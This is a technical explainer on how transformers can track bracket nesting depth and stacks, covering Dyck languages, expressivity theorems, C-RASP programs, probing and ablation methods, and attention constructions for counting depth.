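# How transformers represent nesting depth, counters and stacks

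## Brackets, counters, stacks and the parts of a transformer

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind current large language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or, in most of what follows, single brackets) and predicts the next one. Much of the text these models process is nested. Arithmetic has brackets inside brackets, programs have loops inside functions, and sentences have clauses inside clauses, as in "the keys that the man who lives upstairs lost are here", where "lost" goes with "the man" and "are" with "the keys". Continuing such text correctly requires knowing how many brackets, blocks or clauses are open and which opened last, because that one must close first.

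Neither amount has an upper limit, but a network's memory does. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) made this mismatch exact for recurrent networks in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads text one token at a time and uses a vector of fixed size as memory. If the vector holds $d$ numbers of $p$ bits each, the memory can be in at most $2^{dp}$ states, which is too few to represent every possible list of open brackets. A transformer computes its prediction at each position from the tokens so far, without carrying such a vector along, and it is not obvious where in that computation it would keep a running count or an ordered list.

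### The bracket languages

A formal language is a set of strings over a fixed alphabet. The Dyck languages consist of strings of correctly nested brackets. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, call them a useful sandbox because they have the long-range dependencies and tree structure of real syntax without its other features.

Dyck-1 has one type of bracket. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) describe it in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* with a running total that goes up by 1 for every opening bracket and down by 1 for every closing bracket. A string is accepted if the total never falls below zero and ends at zero. For example, `(())()` is accepted, but `())(` is rejected because its total drops to −1 at the third token, even though it has two opening and two closing brackets.

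Dyck-k has k types, and each closing bracket must have the type of the most recent opening bracket that is still open. Merrill (2021), in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*, gives the grammar, in which $S$ stands for any correct string and $\varepsilon$ for the empty one:

$$S \to S\,S \;\mid\; \varepsilon \;\mid\; (_i\, S\, )_i \qquad (1 \le i \le k)$$

A correct string is either empty, two correct strings side by side, or a correct string inside a matching pair of brackets. So `[()]` belongs to Dyck-2, but `([)]` does not.

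The standard way to check such a string uses a stack, a list that changes only at its end. An opening bracket goes onto the end of the list (a push). A closing bracket removes the last item (a pop), and the two must match. The last item on the list is the stack top. The nesting depth is the length of the list, which in a valid prefix equals the openings minus the closings so far:

$$\text{depth}(w_1 \dots w_i) = \#\text{open}(w_1 \dots w_i) - \#\text{close}(w_1 \dots w_i)$$

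Here is the string `([{}])`, one token at a time. An opening bracket of any type could also come next at every step.

| Token | Depth after it | Stack, oldest first | Bracket that may close next |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 1 | `(` | `)` |
| `[` | 2 | `([` | `]` |
| `{` | 3 | `([{` | `}` |
| `}` | 2 | `([` | `]` |
| `]` | 1 | `(` | `)` |
| `)` | 0 | empty | none |

The stack is the same after the fourth token as after the second, so the pair `{}` doesn't affect anything that follows.

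The depth column alone would not be enough to fill in the last column. The prefixes `([` and `[(` both have depth 2, but only `]` may close the first and only `)` the second. Separate counters for round and square brackets do not distinguish them either, because both prefixes have one of each open and counters do not record order. Ten open brackets of two types can form $2^{10} = 1024$ different stacks, but there are only eleven ways to divide ten between two counters. Merrill makes the general point using counter automata, which are finite-state machines with some whole numbers attached that they can raise, lower, reset and test for zero. The number of configurations a counter automaton can reach grows only polynomially with the length of the input, while Dyck-k with two or more types needs exponentially many. With a single bracket type, a counter can replace the stack, because a stack of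 identical symbols holds no information beyond its length.

(Counters are not weaker than a stack at everything. A machine with two counters can accept the strings that have some number of a's, then as many b's, then as many c's, and a machine with one stack cannot. For nested brackets of several types, though, the stack is what the task requires.)

Suzgun and colleagues brought the shuffle languages into the study of neural networks to separate counting from ordering. Shuffle-k interleaves k strings, each from a Dyck-1 language with its own bracket type. Each type must balance by itself, but different types may cross. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) note in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* that `([)]` is in Shuffle-2 but not Dyck-2, and that `])[(` is in neither. After `([`, Dyck-2 allows only `]` as a closing bracket, while Shuffle-2 allows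 either `]` or `)`. Shuffle-k therefore needs k counters and no stack, so experimenters can add counters by raising k. The models in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2025) learned Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4 and Shuffle-6 as well as Dyck-1.

The distinction made a large difference when Suzgun and colleagues trained LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, a common recurrent design) on Shuffle-2 and Dyck-2, with four hidden units for each language. On strings longer than those in training, the median LSTM got 99.35% of the Shuffle-2 strings entirely right, but only 0.20% of the Dyck-2 strings. The result shows that learning to count is very different from learning to keep a stack, but because four units is very few, it doesn't show how a larger network would do on Dyck-2.

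Hewitt and colleagues proposed a bounded version of Dyck-k because human language rarely nests deeply. In the corpus studies they cite, clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses seldom go more than three levels down. Their version, Dyck-(k,D), contains the Dyck-k strings whose depth never exceeds D. The bound makes the number of possible stacks finite, so a finite-state machine with one state per stack can keep track of them. With two bracket types and a maximum depth of four, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible stacks.

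Brackets can stand in for nesting in general because every context-free language can be built from some Dyck-k, as Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved in 1959. A context-free language is one that a grammar generates by rewriting single symbols regardless of their neighbours. The construction keeps only the Dyck-k strings that pass a finite-state filter, then replaces each bracket with a fixed string. Neither step needs unbounded memory, so all the unlimited nesting comes from the brackets.

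### The parts of a transformer

The input layer looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and adds a positional encoding, a vector that depends only on the token's position. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) lists several kinds of positional encoding. The original transformer used sines and cosines of the position at many frequencies. Theorists often prefer a simpler encoding, such as the single number i/n for position i in a string of length n.

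From then on the model has one running vector per position, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its output, which stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The vector has hundreds of coordinates in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. No single coordinate is special, because rotating the whole space and the weight matrices to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers who search the residual stream for depth or for a stack therefore look for directions and subspaces.

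Attention moves information from one position to another. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes three vectors at every position from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. To update position i, the head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at each position j, turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1 (the softmax function), and outputs the weighted sum of the values:

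$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{m})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{m})}$$

where m is the number of coordinates in a key. Queries and keys settle where the information comes from, and values settle what gets moved. The sums stop at i because of the causal mask, which gives every later position a score of minus infinity and hence a weight of zero. So the vector at position i can depend only on the prefix up to i, and the depth and the stack at i depend on just that prefix too. The mask also supplies some information about order. Without it, and without positional encodings, a transformer would give the same results for a string in any order.

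The feed-forward layer comes after attention and works on each position separately. It applies a linear map, sets negative results to zero, and applies a second linear map. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes attention as carrying information between tokens, and feed-forward layers as doing most of the nonlinear processing within each token. For example, a feed-forward layer could test whether a number delivered by attention is zero, but it could not count brackets itself.

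Layer normalisation keeps activations in a workable range. It subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Doubling a vector therefore leaves the result practically unchanged, so a model that encoded a count only in the length of its residual vector would lose the count at this step. After the last layer, a linear map and a softmax turn the vector at position i into a probability for each possible next token.

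### Hard, soft and uniform attention, and precision

Real transformers use soft attention, which gives every earlier position some weight, however small. Theorists often replace it with hard attention, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring position. For three positions with scores 0, 0 and 2, the soft weights are about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, and the hard weights are 0, 0 and 1. When several positions tie for the highest score, some definitions give all the weight to the leftmost and others divide it among them. Strobl and colleagues show that such differences in definition can lead to results that look contradictory.

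Uniform attention is soft attention in which all the scores are equal, so each of the first i positions gets weight 1/i and the head outputs a plain average. Bhattamishra and colleagues set this up simply by making every key zero, which makes every score zero.

Precision is the number of bits used for each number inside the network. If it stays fixed while the string grows, the weights 1/i eventually round to zero and uniform attention stops working. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) also show in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* that, with fixed precision, a vector of fixed size cannot give every position a different code. Many proofs about the limits of transformers therefore let precision grow with the logarithm of the length. This is a mild allowance, since 17 bits are enough to number 128,000 positions.

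### Probes, ablation and sparse autoencoders

When a trained model closes its brackets correctly, researchers look for the depth or the stack in its activations, the numbers the network computes on a given input. The simplest tool is a linear probe. To build one for depth, they run the model on many strings, record the residual vector $h$ and the true depth at each position, and fit a direction $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is as close as possible to the depth. They then test the fit on other strings. To find the type of bracket on top of the stack, they use a linear classifier instead. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) uses both, along with a probe that maps each vector to 32 numbers so that distances between positions match their distances in the tree of brackets.

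A transformer can also learn to predict depth without encoding the type of the stack top in a form that probes can reliably detect. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained some models to predict the type of the stack top and others to predict depth, all on the same Dyck-2 strings. In the transformers trained on depth, probes for the type of the stack top were 50% to 55% accurate, where guessing between the two types would be 50% accurate.

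A successful probe is limited evidence that a transformer tracks depth. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) stress that probes detect correlations, so a quantity may be readable from the activations even if nothing later in the network uses it. Depth also correlates with simpler things, such as whether the last few tokens were opening brackets, and a probe may pick those up instead.

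Ablation is a test of use. It removes a direction or subspace from the activations while the model runs, and the experimenter measures how much worse the predictions become. For a direction $u$ of length 1, the edited vector is

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$$

so that every activation now has the same value, zero, along $u$. With several directions one subtracts the projection onto all of them. If performance drops, the model depended on something in the removed part, though not necessarily on the quantity that the probe was trained to find. If performance holds up, the model may not have used the direction, or it may have the same information elsewhere. Subspace erasure deals with some of the second possibility: one removes a direction, trains a new probe on what remains, removes the direction that this probe finds, and goes on until no linear probe succeeds.

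A probe can find only what someone has already thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions, usually many more than the residual stream has dimensions, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give the usual training objective:

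$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\, \lVert h - b - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \Omega(z) \,\big], \qquad z = f(h)$$

Here $f$ is a small network that computes the coefficients $z$, the columns of $D$ are the dictionary directions, and $b$ is a constant vector. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding $h$, and the second, with strength $\lambda$, penalises using many directions at once. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one recognisable feature of the text. But the objective rewards only accurate rebuilding and sparsity, and Lamsiyah and colleagues treat whether the method recovers any particular structure, such as a depth or a stack, as a separate question that needs its own test.

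### Four views on where the state is kept

Researchers have proposed four accounts of where a transformer keeps track of nesting, each with its own evidence. Some of these accounts are compatible, since a model could handle depth in one way and the contents of the stack in another.

- The residual stream has a single direction for depth, and the activation moves further along it with every bracket that opens and back with every bracket that closes.
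- The model places counts along a curved manifold that takes up several dimensions, where neighbouring counts lie close together but no straight line passes through them all.
- The model packs the stack, with the types and order of its brackets, into a nonlinear or distributed code in which no single direction carries the state by itself.
- The model stores no stack at all, because the brackets are still there in the text and attention can look up the last unclosed one whenever a prediction depends on it.

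## What a fixed transformer can and cannot recognise

A transformer recognises a language if it accepts every string in the language and rejects every other string. The theorems below are about a fixed transformer, which uses one set of weights for strings of every length and produces its answer in a single pass. The length has to be unbounded because a big enough network could memorise every string up to some maximum length. If the transformer can write out any number of intermediate steps before its answer, it can simulate any Turing machine, and these limits no longer apply.

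Whether transformers can model Dyck-2 depends on the kind of attention assumed. Two theorems reach opposite results, and both are correct under their own assumptions.

### Hard attention

Hahn (2019) proved the first limits on what a fixed transformer can recognise, in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*. One theorem concerns hard attention in which the leftmost position wins ties. The proof uses an idea from circuit theory. It fixes a few input symbols and shows that the output no longer depends on most of the others.

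Suppose a head scores closing brackets above opening ones, regardless of position. If there is a closing bracket at position 3, the head will attend to one of the first three positions whatever the rest of the string contains. In general, scores also depend on position and on earlier layers, so finding the right symbols to fix takes a probabilistic argument. But fixing a small fraction of the string is enough to make each vector in a layer depend on a bounded number of inputs. One can then treat that layer as part of the input and repeat the argument on the next. For any fraction C below 1, Hahn leaves at least Cn symbols free in a string of length n, and the output depends on at most c of them, where c does not grow with n.

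A transformer therefore cannot recognise parity, the set of bit strings with an even number of 1s. Flipping any bit changes the correct answer, but a long string has free bits that do not affect the transformer's output. For Dyck-1, Hahn sets the first fifth of the string to `(` and the last fifth to `)`, then applies the theorem with C = 0.9. That fixes at most another tenth, which leaves enough free positions in the middle to balance the string. Flipping a free bracket that does not affect the output then makes the string unbalanced, but the transformer still accepts or rejects it as before. A transformer that fails on Dyck-1 also fails on every Dyck-k, since Dyck-1 is Dyck-k restricted to one bracket type.

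The proof assumes nothing about the size of the weights, the activation functions or the precision. It doesn't even assume that the layers pass vectors to each other.

The theorem applies only to languages in which a few symbols cannot determine whether a string belongs. Strings made up entirely of 1s are easy for hard attention to recognise, because a single 0 rules a string out and a head can attend to it. Dyck-(k,D) is similar because D + 1 opening brackets in a row break the depth limit, whatever surrounds them. The theorem therefore does not apply when the depth is bounded.

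### Soft attention

For soft attention, Hahn's argument is about how thin the weight on each position becomes. If the weights and embeddings of the network are bounded, all attention scores lie between some −B and B. The numerator of the softmax is then at most $e^{B}$ and each of the n terms in the denominator is at least $e^{-B}$, so

$$\alpha_{ij} \le \frac{e^{2B}}{n}.$$

If one symbol other than the last changes, the vector at its position may change a lot, but it contributes only about 1/n to the averages at other positions. In the next layer, the last position averages over one vector that changed a lot and many that changed by about 1/n, so its change is again about 1/n. The feed-forward layers could magnify the difference, but Hahn assumes they are Lipschitz, meaning their outputs never differ by more than a constant times the difference between their inputs. After any fixed number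 of layers, the output has therefore changed by O(1/n).

This is a problem for Dyck-2, where changing one symbol can change which closing bracket is allowed. For example, the next closing bracket must be `]` after `[()` but `)` after `(()`. For long prefixes that differ in this way, the model's predictions become practically identical, so it does no better than guessing between the two bracket types. Hahn calculates the resulting loss for random strings in which another pair of brackets follows with probability p. Let $P_0$ be a lower bound on the probability that a prefix ends in a closing bracket with another bracket still open. As n grows, the average loss stays at least $P_0(1-p)\log 2$ above the best possible. For parity, the predictions become no better than those of a model that ignores the string.

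The theorem limits a model's confidence but not its accuracy. A model that always assigns 50.01% probability to the right bracket and 49.99% to the wrong one is correct every time. Hahn points out that proving an equally strong limit on accuracy would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

The constants are also large. With scores between −10 and 10, $e^{2B}$ is about 485 million, so the bound doesn't constrain the attention weights on strings shorter than that many tokens. The lemma also applies equally to the token right before the last one, which trained transformers read easily. It describes behaviour in the limit and is weak evidence about strings of a few thousand tokens.

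Bounding the depth does not help here, since `[()` has a depth of only 2. Two other changes do.

Layer normalisation is one way to avoid the limit in Hahn's theorem. If two coordinates hold δ and −δ, dividing by their standard deviation gives 1 and −1 however small δ is, so a difference of 1/n is scaled up to a size that doesn't depend on n. Strobl and colleagues describe how David Chiang and Peter Cholak used this in 2022 to build a transformer that recognises parity with arbitrarily low loss. This works only if nothing is added to the variance before the division, but real implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.00001, a δ of 0.001 becomes about 0.3, and a δ of 0.00001 only about 0.003. Chiang and Cholak also built a Lipschitz version, which gives the right answer for parity at every length but becomes less confident as the input grows, as Hahn's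 theorem requires.

The other change is to let precision grow with log n and mix hard and soft attention. Yao and colleagues proved that a transformer of fixed depth can then generate Dyck-k for every k, meaning that a string belongs to Dyck-k exactly when the model gives each of its tokens at least some fixed probability. They also show how to turn any such generator into a recogniser. Their positional encoding includes i/n, i/n³ and n itself. Neither of Hahn's theorems applies, because the hard-attention theorem requires every head to be hard and the 1/n lemma requires every head to be soft, with bounded scores.

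### Star-free languages and local attention

To compare transformers more generally, theorists match them with classes of languages. The smallest standard class is the star-free languages. These are the regular languages that can be described with union, concatenation and complement but without the star, the operator for unlimited repetition. Dyck-(1,1), the strings of the form `()()()`, is star-free even though it allows unlimited repetition of `()`. Apart from the empty string, it consists of the strings that start with `(`, end with `)` and never contain `((` or `))`, and all of these conditions can be described without the star.

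Equivalently, a language is star-free if no string, when repeated, takes the language's smallest finite-state machine around a loop of two or more states. Parity is not star-free, because repeating `1` switches its machine back and forth between the even and odd states.

Every Dyck-(k,D) passes the test. Repeating a block that raises the depth eventually exceeds the limit, and repeating one that lowers the depth eventually leaves no brackets to close. A block that leaves the depth unchanged takes some brackets off the top of the stack and puts the same number back. Repeating it either breaks a match or produces the same stack as the first pass did, so there is no loop.

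Strobl and colleagues report that Dana Angluin, David Chiang and Andy Yang proved in 2023 that transformers with masked hard attention recognise exactly the star-free languages. The proof covers transformers without positional encodings, in which each head attends only to strictly earlier positions and picks the rightmost when scores tie. These transformers can therefore recognise every Dyck language of bounded depth, but none of unbounded depth.

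Soft attention with fixed precision and no positional encodings is weaker still. Li and Cotterell (2026), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, compare ordinary global heads with local heads, which attend only to a fixed number of preceding tokens and need less computation. The model gives its answer at an end marker, one position after the string. With only global heads, it can test whether something occurred earlier, but not whether the string ends in a given symbol. With only local heads, its answer depends on a fixed number of tokens at the end. A model with both kinds recognises more languages than a model with either kind alone, and a local window of one token is the strongest choice.

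The combined model recognises Dyck-(1,1), which neither kind of head can do alone, but it still cannot recognise Dyck-(1,2). A string in that language can move between depths 0 and 1 any number of times, with long runs of `()` in between, and a run of `()` looks the same at both depths. To tell the depths apart, a model must check what has happened since the last such move. Rightmost-hard attention can do this because it picks out the most recent position that qualifies. Here the idealised attention is more capable than a soft version with realistic precision.

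### AC0 and TC0

The next two classes come from circuits. AC0 consists of the languages that Boolean circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can recognise, with one circuit for each input length. The gates are AND, OR and NOT, and an AND or OR gate may have any number of inputs. Constant depth suits transformers because their number of layers does not grow with the input. Strobl and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Yiding Hao, Dana Angluin and Robert Frank that transformers with leftmost-hard attention recognise only languages in AC0. AC0 contains all the star-free languages, but neither parity nor any unbounded Dyck-k, so the 2022 result gives a second proof of Hahn's hard-attention results.

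TC0 extends AC0 with gates that output 1 if at least half of their inputs are 1. Such gates can count, so TC0 contains parity and every Dyck-k. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that soft-attention transformers with logarithmic precision can recognise only languages in TC0. This is only an upper bound, so there may be languages in TC0 that they cannot recognise.

The class NC1 contains TC0. NC1 circuits have gates with at most two inputs, but their depth may grow with log n. Most researchers believe the two classes are different. If they are, fixed-depth transformers cannot recognise every regular language. One language they could not recognise is the set of sequences of permutations of five objects that put every object back where it started. A finite-state machine needs only 120 states to recognise it, one for each arrangement, yet the problem is as hard as any in NC1.

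Nobody seems to have settled the question. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, October 2026), which compares seven theories, still treats the separation as a conjecture. This section's placements of the Dyck languages do not depend on it.

### Counting with C-RASP

TC0 is an upper bound on what soft-attention transformers can recognise. A small programming language called C-RASP gives a lower bound, because any C-RASP program translates into a soft-attention transformer. *Counting Like Transformers* (Yang and Chiang, 2024) introduced the language. A C-RASP program computes whole numbers and true-or-false values at every position. It can add, subtract and compare numbers and combine truth values, but it can carry information between positions only by counting how many positions up to the current one satisfy a condition.

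This is their program for Dyck-1, with some of the names changed:

```
opens(i)      = number of positions j ≤ i that hold (
closes(i)     = number of positions j ≤ i that hold )
bad(i)        = opens(i) < closes(i)
violations(i) = number of positions j ≤ i where bad(j) is true
accept(i)     = violations(i) = 0 and opens(i) = closes(i)
```

The program's answer is the value of `accept` at the last position. The table shows the program running on the valid string `(())` and the invalid string `())(`.

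| String | Token | opens | closes | bad | violations | accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | `(` | 1 | 0 | no | 0 | no |
| | `(` | 2 | 0 | no | 0 | no |
| | `)` | 2 | 1 | no | 0 | no |
| | `)` | 2 | 2 | no | 0 | **yes** |
| `())(` | `(` | 1 | 0 | no | 0 | no |
| | `)` | 1 | 1 | no | 0 | yes |
| | `)` | 1 | 2 | yes | 1 | no |
| | `(` | 2 | 2 | no | 1 | **no** |

The violation at the third token of `())(` stays in the count from then on, so the last `(` cannot repair it.

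The transformer computes each count with a uniform-attention head, so position i receives the average opens(i)/(i+1) instead of opens(i). The extra 1 in the denominator accounts for a marker at the start of the string. The fraction for closing brackets has the same denominator, so comparing the two fractions gives the same result as comparing the counts. A later layer has to count the violations, because they depend on counts from an earlier layer. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) develops this link between the nesting of counts and the depth of the transformer. Yang and Chiang's translation needs no positional encodings and sets no maximum string length.

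A transformer recomputes a count at each position from the whole prefix, whereas a conventional program would keep one running total and update it at each token. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, translate C-RASP into this running-total form, in a language called Lustre, so that existing software can check whether two programs accept the same strings.

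C-RASP can also handle bounded nesting with several bracket types. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) includes a program for brackets up to depth four, and Altabaa and colleagues prove that C-RASP contains every Dyck-(k,D). One way to do this is to count each bracket type separately at each depth. Openings and closings at a given depth alternate, because a bracket that opens at depth 2, for example, must close before another can open there. As long as every closing bracket has the right type, each type has equal numbers of openings and closings at that depth after each closing. The first closing bracket of the wrong type makes these counts unequal. In `([)]`, the `)` closes from depth 2, where no round bracket has opened. The program needs a set of counts for each type and depth, so its length grows with k times D.

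With no limit on depth, Dyck-2 is outside C-RASP because a program of fixed length has a fixed number of counts, as a counter automaton does. Anything the program computes after position m depends on the first m tokens only through the values of its counts at m, because each later value is the value at m plus what later tokens add. Ten counts can take at most $(m+1)^{10}$ combinations of values, which is fewer than the $2^m$ possible stacks of m brackets from m = 60 on. Two different stacks must then produce the same counts, so the program gives the same answer for both, even when the continuation correctly closes only one of them. C-RASP does contain Shuffle-k, because a program can run the Dyck-1 check once for each bracket type.

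C-RASP's limits do not rule out recognising Dyck-2 with soft attention. C-RASP uses only uniform attention, so it cannot select a single position by its content. For a family of lookup tasks with size parameter m, Altabaa and colleagues found that a C-RASP program must grow at least in proportion to $2^m/m$, while a single soft-attention head of width O(m) is enough. A Dyck-2 transformer can therefore count to find the depth and use a lookup to find the bracket's type, and C-RASP lacks only the lookup.

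Uniform attention can also do more arithmetic than C-RASP allows. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) study properties that depend only on how often each token occurs, not on token order. C-RASP can express such a property only through linear inequalities, such as "more a's than b's". Soft-attention transformers can express any combination of polynomial inequalities, such as "the square of the number of a's is at least the number of b's", without positional encodings or a causal mask. It follows that no algorithm can decide, for every transformer, whether it accepts at least one string, even if the transformers have just two attention layers. The extra power makes little difference for brackets, because balance is already a linear condition and the hard part of Dyck-2 is the order.

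### One layer is too few

None of these classes limits the width of the network. For a single layer, width turns out to be decisive. Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, proved that a one-layer transformer of width m, with H heads and p-bit numbers, can recognise Dyck-(2,2) on strings of length N only if

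$$mH \ge \frac{N-1}{3(p + \log N)}.$$

The proof imagines that Alice knows the symbols at the odd positions of a string, Bob knows those at the even positions, and they want to find out whether the whole string is correct. In a string of adjacent pairs, such as `()[][]()`, Alice has all the opening brackets and Bob has all the closing ones, so they have to compare two complete lists. To handle all strings of length N, they must exchange at least N − 1 bits. They can also find the answer by running the one-layer transformer together. Attention is a weighted sum, so each can add up their own positions and send the total, which takes only 3m(p + log N)H bits. If the transformer always gives the right answer, this number must be at least N − 1.

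A recurrent network avoids the problem, because halfway through a Dyck-(2,2) string it has to store at most two open brackets. A second attention layer also avoids it, and two layers are enough for bounded Dyck languages. The second layer's scores can depend on the first layer's output, so Alice and Bob can no longer add up their separate shares.

In Bhattamishra and colleagues' experiments, one-layer transformers of width 256 were almost perfect up to length 100 and struggled on longer strings, while two-layer models of width 64 were almost perfect up to length 400. The theorem predicts that one-layer models will do worse, but it doesn't explain this failure, because at length 400 with 32-bit numbers it requires an mH of only 4. Something about training must have limited the one-layer models instead. The theorem's requirement becomes demanding only at much greater lengths. With 16-bit numbers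 and 100,000 tokens, for example, mH has to exceed 1,000.

### All context-free languages

A transformer that recognises Dyck-k may not be able to recognise every context-free language, even though each such language can be built from some Dyck-k by filtering its strings with a finite-state machine and then replacing symbols. The replacement can turn different brackets into the same text, so a recogniser has to work out which bracket string produced the text it sees. Evaluating Boolean formulas is a context-free problem as hard as any in NC1, so no fixed-depth transformer can do it if TC0 and NC1 differ.

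Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) show in *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* that O(log N) loops and O(N⁶) padding symbols are enough extra computation for a transformer to recognise every context-free language. Looping means running the same block of layers several times, and padding means adding blank symbols after the input to make room for more parallel work. The result assumes logarithmic precision and hard attention that averages over ties.

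The construction checks, for every stretch of the string, whether a given grammar symbol could have produced it. It does the same for stretches with a gap that another symbol fills. A well-chosen gap splits the parse tree into parts of similar size, so a logarithmic number of rounds is enough. However, the number of cases is large. A stretch with a gap has four endpoints, so there are about N⁴ such stretches, and each can be split further in about N² ways.

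For a string of 100 tokens, N⁶ is a trillion, which Jerad and colleagues call potentially impractical. If the language is unambiguous, meaning every string has at most one parse, O(N³) padding is enough, but with O(log² N) loops. If each grammar rule also has at most one symbol left to expand on its right-hand side, O(N²) padding and O(log N) loops are enough. These figures are all upper bounds, so methods that use less padding or fewer loops may exist. The fixed-depth construction by Yao and colleagues recognises Dyck-k without looping or padding.

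The table shows which classes each language belongs to. A "no" in the TC0 column would also rule out fixed-depth soft attention with logarithmic precision, while a "no" under C-RASP rules out only solutions by counting.

| Language | Fixed-precision soft attention, global and local heads, no positional encodings | Star-free | AC0 | C-RASP | TC0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Relation to transformers* | *exact* | *exact for masked hard attention* | *upper bound for hard attention* | *lower bound for soft attention* | *upper bound for soft attention with log precision* |
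| Dyck-(1,1) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Dyck-(k,D), D ≥ 2 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Dyck-1 | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Shuffle-k | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Dyck-k, k ≥ 2 | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Parity | no | no | no | no | yes |
| All context-free languages | no | no | no | no | no, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |

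## How attention can compute depth and find the matching bracket

A single attention head can count brackets. Its value is +1 at every opening bracket and −1 at every closing bracket, and its attention is uniform, so position i receives the average

$$\frac{1}{i}\sum_{j \le i} v_j = \frac{\text{depth}(w_1 \dots w_i)}{i}.$$

For the prefix `([]{}` this gives:

| Position | Token | Value | Depth | Head's output |
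|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | `[` | +1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | `]` | −1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | `{` | +1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | `}` | −1 | 1 | 1/5 |

Dividing by i makes depth hard to recover from the output. Positions 1, 3 and 5 have the same depth but different outputs, and positions 1 and 2 have the same output despite their different depths. A one-level change in depth also changes the output by only 1/i, which is 0.001 at position 1,000.

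The head writes its output along a single direction in the residual stream. At any one position, the possible depths are evenly spaced along that direction, but the spacing shrinks at later positions. A linear probe that gives the exact depth at position 100 would therefore give a tenth of the true depth at position 1,000.

The sign of the output is always right, which is enough for Dyck-1. With several bracket types, a network has to compare depths at different positions, so it needs to remove the factor 1/i.

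### Recovering the depth

To undo the division, the network needs the number 1/i. It can get this from a positional encoding, or from another uniform head whose value is 1 at a start token and 0 everywhere else, if the count of positions includes that token.

The two numbers give each position i a point (depth/i, 1/i) in a plane. In the example, the three positions at depth 1 have the points (1, 1), (1/3, 1/3) and (1/5, 1/5), which lie on one ray from the origin. The two positions at depth 2 have the points (1, 1/2) and (1/2, 1/4), which lie on another ray. The direction of a point from the origin gives the depth, and points at the same depth get closer to the origin as i increases.

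*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects several ways to proceed from depth/i. The obvious one is to multiply it by i, but a feed-forward layer whose activation function only sets negative numbers to zero cannot multiply two activations. Smoother activation functions can approximate the product, with an error bound that grows with the cube of the inputs. Another limit is that if the positional encodings are bounded, so is every number in the network, and no fixed network can hold the plain depth of arbitrarily deep strings. Dyck-(k,D) avoids this limit because its strings never nest deeper than D.

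A feed-forward layer can instead compare the depth with a constant c. Let x = (depth − c)/i, and let ReLU(x) be x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The layer computes

$$\frac{\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - \varepsilon)}{\varepsilon},$$

which is 0 if x ≤ 0, rises in a straight line, and is 1 from x = ε on. The smallest positive x is 1/i, so with ε = 0.001 the comparison is exact up to position 1,000. At position 2,000, a depth of c + 1 gives only 0.5. The network could use 1/i as the tolerance and leave out the division by ε. The answer would then be either 0 or 1/i, which is correct at every length but shrinks just as the count did.

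Layer normalisation removes the factor altogether. A linear map first produces the four numbers depth/i, 1/i and their negatives, whose mean is zero. Dividing them by their standard deviation gives, for depth d,

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{d^2+1}}\,\big(d,\; 1,\; -d,\; -1\big).$$

The i has cancelled, so all positions at the same depth now have the same vector, and each ray has become one point on a circle. The drawback is that neighboring depths get closer together as depth increases. Depths 1 and 2 are 18 degrees apart, but depths 10 and 11 are only half a degree apart.

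### Finding the last open bracket

Yao and colleagues use layer normalisation in their two-layer generator for Dyck-(k,D), with a formula that spreads the depths more evenly. The first layer computes depth/i with a uniform head. Its feed-forward layer forms d/i, (D + 2 − d)/i and their negatives, and sets every other coordinate to zero so that nothing else affects the normalisation. After normalising, it drops the negative copies. The bracket's type and position are still in the residual stream, because the layer only adds to it. The new depth vector is

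$$\mathbf{d} = (\cos\theta_d,\ \sin\theta_d), \qquad \theta_d = \arctan\frac{d}{D+2-d}.$$

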